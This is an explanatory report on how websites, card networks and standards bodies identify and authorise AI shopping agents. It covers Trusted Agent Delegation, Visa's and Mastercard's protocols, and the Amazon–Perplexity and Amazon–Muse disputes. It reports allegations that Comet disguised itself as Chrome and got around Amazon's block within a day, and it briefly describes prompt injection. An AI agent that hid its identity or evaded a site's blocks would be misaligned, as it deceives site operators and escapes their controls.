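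The operator writes its own card, so a fraudster can claim to run a helpful shopping assistant. Somebody has to check the claim before adding the link. Open registries would let sites choose among several gatekeepers, and an agent that one registry refused could apply to another.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, backs a different system called the Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's identity to a domain name and records registrations in a public log. If someone registers a false agent under the airline's name, the airline can find the entry by searching the log, whereas in a private database it might go unnoticed for months. A well-designed log also makes it hard for the registry to delete the entry without anyone noticing. The news site Claw Times reports that Cloudflare supports the service alongside Web Bot Auth and the Signature Agent Card. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit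 that hosts shared software projects, took on the service in autumn 2026, according to Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*. That should make the service less dependent on GoDaddy.

On 13 November 2026, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra released the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, which bypasses security vendors. An agent uses it to identify itself to a site and learn what it may do there. The analytics software company Fullstory reports that Muse looks for Poppy first on every site it visits and that Shopify has enabled the protocol for all its merchants. Two large companies can thus connect millions of shoppers and shops without applying to Cloudflare. A start-up with a new agent has no such partner, so an open registry is more useful to it.

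None of these systems measures how agents behave. An entry in the Agent Name Service can show that today's agent.example is the same agent as last month's, so sites can attach a reputation to that name, as email providers do with domain names. The reputation has to come from whoever watches the traffic, and the large vendors see the most of it.

### One assistant, four clients

Even a fair and accurate list would give agent.example a single rating, although thousands of people may be using it. On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity credential World ID, proposed a remedy called Trusted Agent Delegation, and they are forming a coalition to develop it. Bryan Becker, who directs the relevant products at Cloudflare, set out the proposal in the company's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026).

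To illustrate the problem, Becker's post describes Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. One client disputes a purchase, and the shop can't prove who authorised it because it dealt only with Ezra. Another client has Ezra guess passwords at a bank. The bank can ban Ezra, but that also locks out the three clients who did nothing wrong.

A hosted agent puts websites in the same position. In the past, a site could learn to recognise a customer by their device, IP address and browser. When many people use the same hosted agent, their requests look alike, so the site has to either admit them all, including any attempts to guess passwords, or block them all.

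The post lists 14 such problems, including disputed purchases, shared subscriptions and security checks that no longer work. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, observes that websites bear the burden of almost all of them. Becker's main principle is that customers and sites should keep the same relationship, and the same responsibilities for security, when an agent acts as an intermediary.

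Better identification wouldn't solve all 14. On Cloudflare's earnings call, Prince described an agent that reads the menus of 1,000 restaurants to choose one dinner. The other 999 restaurants pay to serve the pages and gain nothing. Knowing the diner's identity wouldn't help them either, unless they could charge for the visit or advertise to the diner later.

### Can sites simply block agents?

Becker argues that sites could once block intermediaries, such as VPNs, and ask users to switch them off, but that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". As Rijo points out, the post doesn't give the current size of agent traffic or predict when it will overtake human browsing. At the joint presentation with Tools for Humanity, Becker said that bots produce 51% of traffic and predicted that their share would reach 99% "pretty quickly". The 51% figure covers all automation, and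 agents are still a small part of that, so most sites can refuse hosted agents without losing many visitors.

In October 2026, the large American banks JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each said they would not let outside agents log in as customers, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Schwab's chief executive said the firm was stopping 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo's new terms instead allow agents at the customer's own risk and treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer.

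The banks' reasons for refusing agents only partly fit Becker's account. An agent with a customer's password has all of that customer's permissions, and the bank can't tell the agent from the customer. Trusted Agent Delegation is meant to help with that. But agents could also move savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% interest to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, and one estimate put the cost to banks at $47 billion a year. A bank worried about losing deposits would still have a reason to refuse an agent it could identify perfectly.

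Wells Fargo's terms also show another way to handle the disputed purchase in the Ezra example. A site's contract can make the customer liable for whatever the agent does. This needs no new technology, but it works only for customers with an account, and they bear any losses from the agent's mistakes.

### Four levels of user identification

Under the proposal, a site would choose how much it needs to know about an agent's user, depending on the risk of what the user wants to do. Biometric Update describes four levels:

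| Level | What identifies the user | What the site can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | The agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between the requests of one agent instance | That session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | The same user in later sessions |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | The same person across services |

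Suppose one user of agent.example tries a series of stolen cards at the airline. With no identifier, the airline can only block agent.example entirely and lose every customer who uses it. With a session-level identifier, it can end that user's session, but the user can open another a minute later. With an account-level identifier, the block lasts until the user gets a new account, which takes longer if agent.example checks sign-ups carefully. With a unique identifier, the user would need somebody else's identity document or credential to get around the block. The airline might ask for no identifier when an agent searches for flights, and for an account-level one when it pays.

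Identifiers would also let honest customers build a good record. The airline could keep serving someone who has bought tickets for years, even if that person's requests now look automated. But the proposal is also meant to spot people who keep changing identities to avoid a history, and people who do this for privacy could attract the same suspicion as fraudsters.

The four levels show which user an agent serves, but not what the user authorised. The airline could prove that the 420-euro ticket came from a particular account without knowing about the 300-euro limit. Cloudflare's post points to OAuth, an established standard for giving software limited access to an account. But the partners doubt that tight limits will be enough, because agents usually ask for broad permissions and people may prefer an agent that works without restrictions.

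### Blocking one account with a hashed user ID

Cloudflare already offers some customers a way to act against a single user of an agent. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* introduces the hashed user ID, which Cloudflare makes by running a username through a hash function. The same username on the same domain always produces the same ID, and the ID doesn't directly reveal the name. IDs differ between domains, so a person's ID at an airline doesn't match their ID at a bank.

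When agent.example logs in to the airline as one of its users, Cloudflare can flag that the login request came from a personal agent and show the hashed ID of the account. If that account keeps claiming refunds dishonestly, the airline can write a firewall rule against the ID without blocking other people who use the agent. The feature is in early access and available only to companies on Cloudflare's enterprise bot-management plan.

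The method needs a username, so it can't tell apart users who haven't logged in. It also works poorly for one of Becker's own examples, in which a client guesses passwords through Ezra, because the usernames in the login requests belong to the victims. Blocking their hashed IDs would protect those accounts for a while but lock out their owners, and the client could move on to other usernames. To stop the client, the bank needs an identifier for them, which only Ezra's operator or a third party can provide.

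### A duty to act on reports

Trusted Agent Delegation would therefore require operators to act against users whom websites report as abusive, much as mailing services act on spam complaints. Cloudflare plans to make operators show evidence of such controls before it grants them verified status. An operator that ignored reports could thus lose the listing that gets its agent into many websites.

The public would probably support this. The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 American adults, and 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. At present the site usually absorbs the loss. The operator is also better able to act than the site, because it knows which user sent the agent.

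Disputed reports will be the hard cases. A shop might report a user whose agent only compares prices, and the operator would have to decide whether that is abuse, weighing the shop's account against its own customer's. Cloudflare would then have to judge whether the operator had done enough. Delisting a small operator is easy, but if Cloudflare delisted Muse, many of Cloudflare's customers would lose shoppers. The formal power to delist may therefore not be enough, as the telephone industry's reluctance to punish false attestations suggests.

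### Who would supply the identities

Tools for Humanity has an interest in the unique level, because its World ID is one product that could satisfy it. Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, says that World ID has more than 40 million users and that nearly half of them have verified themselves in person. Sada's argument against the alternatives also favours such a product. Sada argues that people can and will use AI to fake any signal that originates in the digital world, sometimes within 12 months of its introduction. CAPTCHAs prove only that a human was present at one moment, and identity checks prove control of an account.

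Much of this argument is right regardless of who makes it. An airline can't use a CAPTCHA to identify which of an agent's users is misbehaving. But someone who passes an in-person check can still lend or sell the credential afterwards, so the check doesn't entirely solve the problem. World has also released AgentKit, software for attaching proof-of-human credentials to agents, and Tools for Humanity plans to update its own delegation software to support the new framework. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and runs OpenAI, whose Dots agents are among the products the framework would cover.

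The proposal leaves room for competitors. A government ID would also satisfy the unique level, and the account level can use an identifier from the operator. The partners have invited agent builders, identity-checking companies and payment providers to join a working group. Rijo noted on 8 November that the coalition's members were unnamed, so it was impossible to tell whether any operator had agreed to the new duties. Meta, the largest operator, launched Poppy five days later, which suggests that it was at least pursuing its own plan.

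### Privacy and linkability

An identifier that stays the same everywhere can be used to link a person's activities, a concern Biometric Update raises about the proposal. If the airline, a pharmacy and a dating site all receive the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can combine them, even if none of the records contains a name.

The partners reply that sites would ask for identification in proportion to the risk, so most visits wouldn't need a persistent identifier. That relies on sites showing restraint, but a shop that profits from knowing its customers has an incentive to ask for more than the risk justifies, and an agent will supply an identifier without the irritation a person feels when filling in a form.

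A cryptographic credential can reduce the problem by producing a different identifier for each site, just as Cloudflare's hashed user ID differs between domains. The airline could then recognise a returning customer but could not match its records with the pharmacy's. However, the airline's ban would not apply elsewhere, so a fraudster could use the same stolen cards at another airline. Cloudflare's post also refers to MoLE, a protocol for limiting the rate of requests without identifying users.

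### No timetable, and little hold over local agents

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity want the coalition to examine existing protocols first and then take well-defined problems to the IETF, but they have given no dates. The Web Bot Auth group's charter excludes the central problems, so the IETF would have to change the charter or start another group. Web Bot Auth took almost a year and a half to get from its first mailing list to an adopted draft, and it had the simpler task of identifying the operator. Cloudflare can move faster on its own by tightening the conditions for verified status, but operators would then be following one company's rules before any standards body had agreed to them.

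The framework deals mainly with hosted agents, which run on somebody else's servers, and Becker's post treats local agents separately. The operator of a hosted agent can attach an account identifier to each request and suspend a user whom a site reports. The maker of an agent that runs on a home laptop may not see its requests at all, and if the agent is open-source, the user can modify it to leave out the identifier.

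"We need to make sure these agents have more access," Becker said at the presentation, because users would otherwise choose an agent that doesn't follow the rules. This is a good reason for sites to reward agents that identify their users, but it also limits how much sites can demand. If the airline insists on World ID for a cheap flight to Oslo, a customer who doesn't want to provide it can give the task to a browser extension, and the airline will see an ordinary copy of Chrome.

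## Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance: identifying shopping agents

When agent.example pays for the ticket to Oslo, the airline needs to know more than who runs the agent. If the customer later tells the bank that they never authorised the payment, the bank can take the money back from the airline under the card network's rules (a chargeback), possibly after the passenger has flown. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a merchant has to establish whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific, authenticated user, and whether that user gave it valid instructions for this purchase. A Web Bot Auth signature only helps the merchant establish whether the agent is legitimate.

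Card networks already had a system, called 3-D Secure, for checking that the person paying online is the cardholder, but it relies on a person being at the keyboard. The customer's bank receives up to 150 pieces of data about the device and its user, and lets the payment through if they look normal. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains why hosted agents fail this check. The bank sees a data-centre address and no typing, so it asks for proof that a human is present, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment times out.

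### One purchase under Visa's protocol

Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and released it in October 2025. Both the operator and the customer have to enrol before agent.example can use the protocol.

The agent's operator joins Visa Intelligent Commerce, the programme through which agents pay with Visa cards. Visa gives the operator identifiers, enters it in an agent registry and takes its software through testing and certification, each of which needs Visa's approval. The customer then adds a card in the agent's app. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number, so the agent doesn't have to keep the real one. The customer's bank may ask for proof of identity, such as a texted code or an approval in the bank's app. The customer then sets up a passkey, a cryptographic login bound to their phone or laptop. If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't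 create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exception.

The purchase itself takes six steps. The payment steps here follow Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide*, from a payment company that Visa owns.

1. The customer asks for a flight to Oslo for under 300 euros and consents to the instruction with the passkey. The agent registers the instruction with Visa.
2. The agent searches the airline's site with signed requests, tagged as browsing.
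3. It finds a ticket for 280 euros and asks for the payment credentials, quoting the instruction's ID. It receives the card token.
4. It sends the airline a signed order, tagged as paying, with data about the customer and the card.
5. The airline or its security vendor checks the signature, and the airline charges the card.
6. The agent reports the result, so that there is a record of what happened to the instruction.

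The order in the fourth step might begin like this:

```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
                 created=1796464800;
                 expires=1796468400;
                 keyid="(identifier of the agent's public key)";
                 alg="Ed25519";
                 nonce="(a value the agent uses only once)";
                 tag="agent-payer-auth"
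Signature: sig2=:(the signature):
```

This signature is stricter than the one Web Bot Auth requires, because it must cover the page as well as the host name and must include a nonce. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Cloudflare runs the checks for merchants, including one for reused nonces. Browsing has its own tag, "agent-browser-auth", so an airline can let agents look at fares without letting them buy.

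The biggest change is that Visa hosts the key directory, instead of each operator hosting its own, and includes only agents it has registered. The airline doesn't have to vet agent.example, because a key in that directory means Visa has approved the operator.

If the customer consents, the data about them can include an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the airline already has on file. The payment data has its own signature and a hash, a short value computed from the card credentials. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, which explains how to test such orders, tells merchants to check that the hash matches the credentials they receive and that the payment data is tied to the same nonce. Otherwise someone could attach one customer's payment data to another order.

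The airline still doesn't see the 300-euro limit in the request and relies on the network to enforce it. FBT Gibbons writes that if the agent tries to spend more than the customer allowed, the protocol rejects the transaction before authorisation and leaves an audit trail. The payment for the 420-euro ticket should therefore fail before the airline sells the ticket.

Approval doesn't replace other fraud checks. According to Digital Commerce 360's *Visa and Akamai partner on fraud prevention for agentic commerce* (2025), Akamai, which also works with Visa, adds its own data on network behaviour and known threats. In the same article, Patrick Sullivan, Akamai's technology chief for security strategy, says merchants must now validate the agent and the consumer at the same time.

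### A signed record of the user's instruction

Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, works similarly. Operators register with Mastercard, which hosts its own key directory, and agents sign their requests with the same kind of signature. Mastercard issues "agentic tokens" that tie an agent to an individual user.

In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It turns the user's instruction into a signed record that other parties can check for themselves. The record has up to three layers, which Legal Context Protocol, a related project for merchants, summarises with their approximate lifetimes. For the Oslo ticket they might contain:

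| Layer | Who signs | Content | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer | This person holds this card | About a year |
| Intent | The user | The agent may spend up to 300 euros at an airline | About 15 minutes, or 24 hours to 30 days if the agent buys alone |
| Action | The agent | It bought this ticket from airline.example for 280 euros | About 5 minutes |

The third layer exists only when the agent buys without asking the user again. If agent.example then bought the 420-euro ticket, anyone comparing the second and third layers could see that it had exceeded its authority. An agent can't raise the limit undetected, because the change would invalidate the user's signature.

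The parties see different parts of the record. The airline learns that the authorisation is valid, the bank sees the transaction history, and whoever handles a dispute learns whether the purchase was within the limits. This is possible because the format lets the holder reveal individual facts without invalidating the signature over the rest.

The main weakness is that software can enforce only some kinds of limit. Under *Verifiable Intent*, agent-intent's published specification, software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, while details such as a product's name, size or colour only provide context. An agent that bought a 280-euro ticket for the wrong day could pass every check.

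Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which doesn't belong to a card network, also keeps signed records of what the user authorised, called mandates. FBT Gibbons describes an Intent Mandate for what the user wants and a Cart Mandate for the basket. These also protect against prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. According to Dock's *Agent Payments Protocol*, the current version has one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment, along with receipts. Nawrocki (2026) reports in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that since April 2026 AP2 has also supported purchases with no human present, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

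The schemes can work together because the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay let a merchant recognise an approved agent, while AP2 and Verifiable Intent give the merchant evidence of the user's instruction. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol limits the damage differently, with a payment token that works only for one merchant and one basket total.

### The FIDO Alliance takes over

If merchants had to support a different record for each network and each AI company, they might support none. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop common standards. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent.

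FIDO divided the work between two groups. A new Agentic Authentication group deals with how users delegate tasks to agents and how services can tell a user's actions from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The existing Payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing the specifications for purchases. Competitors are at least working together, although Nawrocki points out that the donation also keeps Google deeply involved.

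Neither group appears to have finished a standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as under development, and in November 2026 Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) still listed AP2 as under development. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September and took comments for a month. EMVCo may next consider a marker that identifies agent purchases as they pass between banks.

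People also disagree about how much a passkey proves. At FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov argued that a passkey alone can't show whether a human or an agent approved an action, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). iProov has released open-source software that checks for a live face instead. The company benefits from this argument because it sells face verification, but the problem is real if an agent controls the device that holds the passkey. However, checking the user's face at every purchase would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

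### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Card networks, unlike the IETF, have binding rules on who bears the loss when a payment is disputed. Banks agree to a network's rules to issue its cards or process its payments, and merchants accept many of those rules through their contracts with banks. A network can therefore give a merchant a reason to trust an agent's signature by moving the loss to someone else, whereas a web standard can only specify how to check the signature.

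Visa added agents to its public rules in April 2026. According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, the 24 October edition requires an agent provider to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before storing a card or acting on an instruction. Each instruction must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder set. The order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider, but the cardholder is responsible for whatever the provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the rules as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

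These rules work differently in three kinds of dispute.

**The customer denies the order.** If a thief enrolled a stolen card with an agent, the cardholder did not authorise the order, and existing fraud rules apply. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. For debit cards, the cap is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days and $500 after that, though a customer who does not report an unauthorised charge within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose more. If the customer did give the instruction and now denies it, a signed record would help the airline show that they gave it.

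**The agent exceeds its limit.** Suppose the checks fail and the customer gets the 420-euro ticket. The agent provider has broken Visa's rule about following the cardholder's criteria, but Visa's rules also make the cardholder responsible, and they contain no new procedure for recovering the extra 120 euros. Regulation E, the US rule on debit payments, may not help either. Under the regulator's reading, a customer who lends a card to a relative is liable for everything the relative buys until the customer tells the bank to stop the purchases. Regulators haven't decided whether an AI agent counts as a person the customer has lent the card to. For credit cards, liability depends on whether the agent had "apparent authority", which is just as untested.

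**An agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy the wrong thing.** TinyFish, which builds web agents, gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight after a customer allows purchases "under $500 at travel merchants". The card was valid, the price was within the limit and the merchant did nothing wrong. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for this, and the files banks exchange have no place for the user's original request or the agent's reasons. FBT Gibbons expects these purchases to become one of the most important areas of dispute, because the customer authorised the agent but not the result.

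Lawyers at FBT Gibbons also see a gap in how card networks classify payments. Card rules distinguish payments that the cardholder makes, in person or online, from those that a merchant initiates later with the cardholder's prior permission, such as subscription charges. If an agent waits three weeks for a fare to fall and then buys the ticket, its payment fits neither category, because the cardholder isn't present and may never have dealt with the airline the agent chooses.

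Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons examined them. The company expanded Agent Pay on 30 September 2026, but Chargeflow found nothing about disputes in the announcement. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This promise is much clearer than Visa's position, and it gives American Express a strong reason to be careful about which agents it registers.

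Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the Authenticate conference that credit card regulation protects people for now, but that agents will need their own regulation in the long term. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules for agents in its Digital Fairness Act. The Act would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. It would also require an agent's provider to disclose any payment for recommending a deal and to get the consumer's confirmation. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

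This protection depends on paying by card. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. These payments have no chargebacks, so a customer whose agent bought the wrong flight this way would have to ask the airline for a refund.

### Adoption and the problem of approval

Published figures show that agents have made real purchases through these programmes, but still only a few. In December 2025 Visa reported hundreds of purchases in controlled pilots. On 2 July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live purchases from independent merchants in Europe. TinyFish counts more than 30 card issuers in that launch, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, but only four merchants, one of them the travel site lastminute.com. Visa says a separate programme in Asia Pacific, which helps card issuers prepare, has over 50 partners.

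OpenAI, the largest AI company to join so far, may bring in many more customers. On 13 November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The wallet began with adult subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States, who approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. This approval step largely avoids the hardest disputes for now. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

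Visa's control over the directory has drawn criticism since the launch. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* warned that the approval process could favour large technology companies over start-ups, or that Visa could come under pressure to block competitors' agents. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, replied that approval ensures agents meet Visa's standards for trust and reliability, and that Visa was working with Google, OpenAI, Stripe and standards bodies to make their systems compatible. Birwadker did not give the specific criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval, and Visa wouldn't say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took.

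Compatibility would keep small operators from having to build the same thing several times, but they would still need approval. Visa's documentation describes a more practical route, in which an "agent enabler" can hold the necessary identifier and connect smaller agents that don't have their own. The enabler handles much of the certification work, but it still has to register each agent's company with Visa, including its legal name and a business number, and a hobbyist with an open-source agent has no company to register.

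An unapproved agent can still type the customer's card number into the airline's checkout form, as a person would. But the airline gets none of the evidence that Visa's protocol provides, and may block the agent as a bot before it reaches the form. Merchants can also refuse approved agents, because they decide which agents to admit. Amazon, for example, has turned away outside shopping agents.

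## Amazon's identification rule and its disputes with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's conditions of use require every AI agent that uses its store to identify itself. The requirement is contractual and does not use the keys and registries that the card networks rely on. Perplexity and Meta declined to follow it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026.

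### What the Agent Terms require

The rules for agents are part of the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers accept. The archive record ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reproduces the clause from a version dated 5 May 2026. An agent must:

- put "Agent/[agent name]" in the user-agent string of every request
- not hide that it is an agent, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or solving CAPTCHAs
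- answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is a human or a computer
- not get around any measure that blocks or limits agents
- stay away from any Amazon service if Amazon asks it to

In a notice to merchants who sell through its store, Amazon announced similar rules for the software they use.

Suppose the customer who wanted a flight to Oslo now asks agent.example to buy a suitcase. A request that follows the first rule might look like this:

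```
GET /s?k=suitcase HTTP/1.1
Host: www.amazon.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome/(version)
            Agent/ExampleAgent
```

Nothing in this request proves that it came from agent.example, since anyone can copy a user-agent string. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the rule to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. A signed request would be much stronger evidence, but a signature alone would not satisfy Amazon's terms, which require the user-agent text.

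The text still helps Amazon, which can use one filter to find every agent that follows the rule and can limit or refuse any of them. An agent that omits the text breaks the contract, which gives Amazon a ground for complaint even if the agent does no other harm. But Amazon's customers accepted that contract, and an agent's operator may never have agreed to it. ConductAtlas notes that Amazon can close the accounts of customers who let non-compliant agents in, though Amazon would then lose their business.

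The rule would be awkward to apply to local agents because they share a browser with the user. The browser would have to add the identifying text when the agent clicks and remove it when the user takes over.

### Amazon sues over Comet

Comet, the product at the centre of the Perplexity case, is a local agent of this kind. It is a web browser released in 2025 with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a suitcase, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer.

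Amazon and Perplexity had clashed before Comet appeared. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon claims that in November 2024 a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said it had noticed Comet in its store in early August, presenting itself as Google Chrome, and had asked Perplexity to follow the Agent Terms. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block. Whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string at that point is still in dispute.

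Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

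Perplexity argued that a user's agent has the user's rights. The company said that login details stayed on the user's device and never reached its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025), and that people may choose their own assistant. It also attacked Amazon's motives, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

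### The first ruling favours Amazon

In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The cost of the time Amazon's staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet easily passed the $5,000 threshold.

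Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, from 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered its users' contacts from several social networks, and users gave it their Facebook logins. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had agreed to it, and that the company broke the law by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter. No court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

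If the injunction had stood, a site could have exposed an operator to a hacking claim by telling it to keep its agents out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) drew a similar lesson for websites and agent makers. But Chesney had delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

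### Who accesses Amazon, the user or Perplexity?

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel. The decision depended on the meaning of "access", and the panel did not address authorisation.

Perplexity argued that its computers had never contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that the Assistant, unlike Safari, acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should answer for what the Assistant does.

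Smith's reasoning ran as follows:

1. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. That means a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer means to enter the system. The court therefore had to ask whether Perplexity used the tool to enter Amazon's system.
3. It did not, on the evidence so far. The user entered, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not enough to count as entry by Perplexity.
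4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could also have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity in.

*Power Ventures* did not settle the question of access, because the court in that case had assumed access and focused on authorisation. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The panel was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this harm too abstract. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them anyway.

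McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, and thought the appeals court agreed. Smith's opinion is more modest and applies only to this law and this record. Smith leaves open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's system, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, Smith adds that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

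The distinction between user and operator is rather thin for software like this, since Perplexity's servers work out the steps between "find me a suitcase" and the order. The distinction also makes the browser's location important, because Perplexity could not have argued that its computers never contacted Amazon's if the same servers had controlled a browser in its own data centre. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as potentially giving developers some protection. That protection is clearest for local agents, which are the hardest for websites to recognise.

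### The amended lawsuit

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The new complaint relied more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity asked for dismissal, but at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights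 Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

The judge has since dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Those claims could show how far the August ruling extends if the mobile version depends more on Perplexity's servers than the desktop browser does. For now, no injunction bars Comet from Amazon's store, and no court has decided whether Perplexity must obey the Agent Terms.

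### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and within a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

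Amazon made three main complaints.

Meta never asked Amazon for access. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Meta's Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. That comparison better supports a right to opt out than a duty to ask first. Amazon also takes an opt-out approach with its own "Buy for Me" feature, which sends an agent to buy from other shops. Amazon says this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But some small retailers objected that Amazon had listed their products without permission, as Gehan and McLaughlin reported for the technology news site The Information.

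Muse does not send the identifying text that Amazon's terms require. It signs only some of its requests, so Amazon could not rely on signatures to identify it instead.

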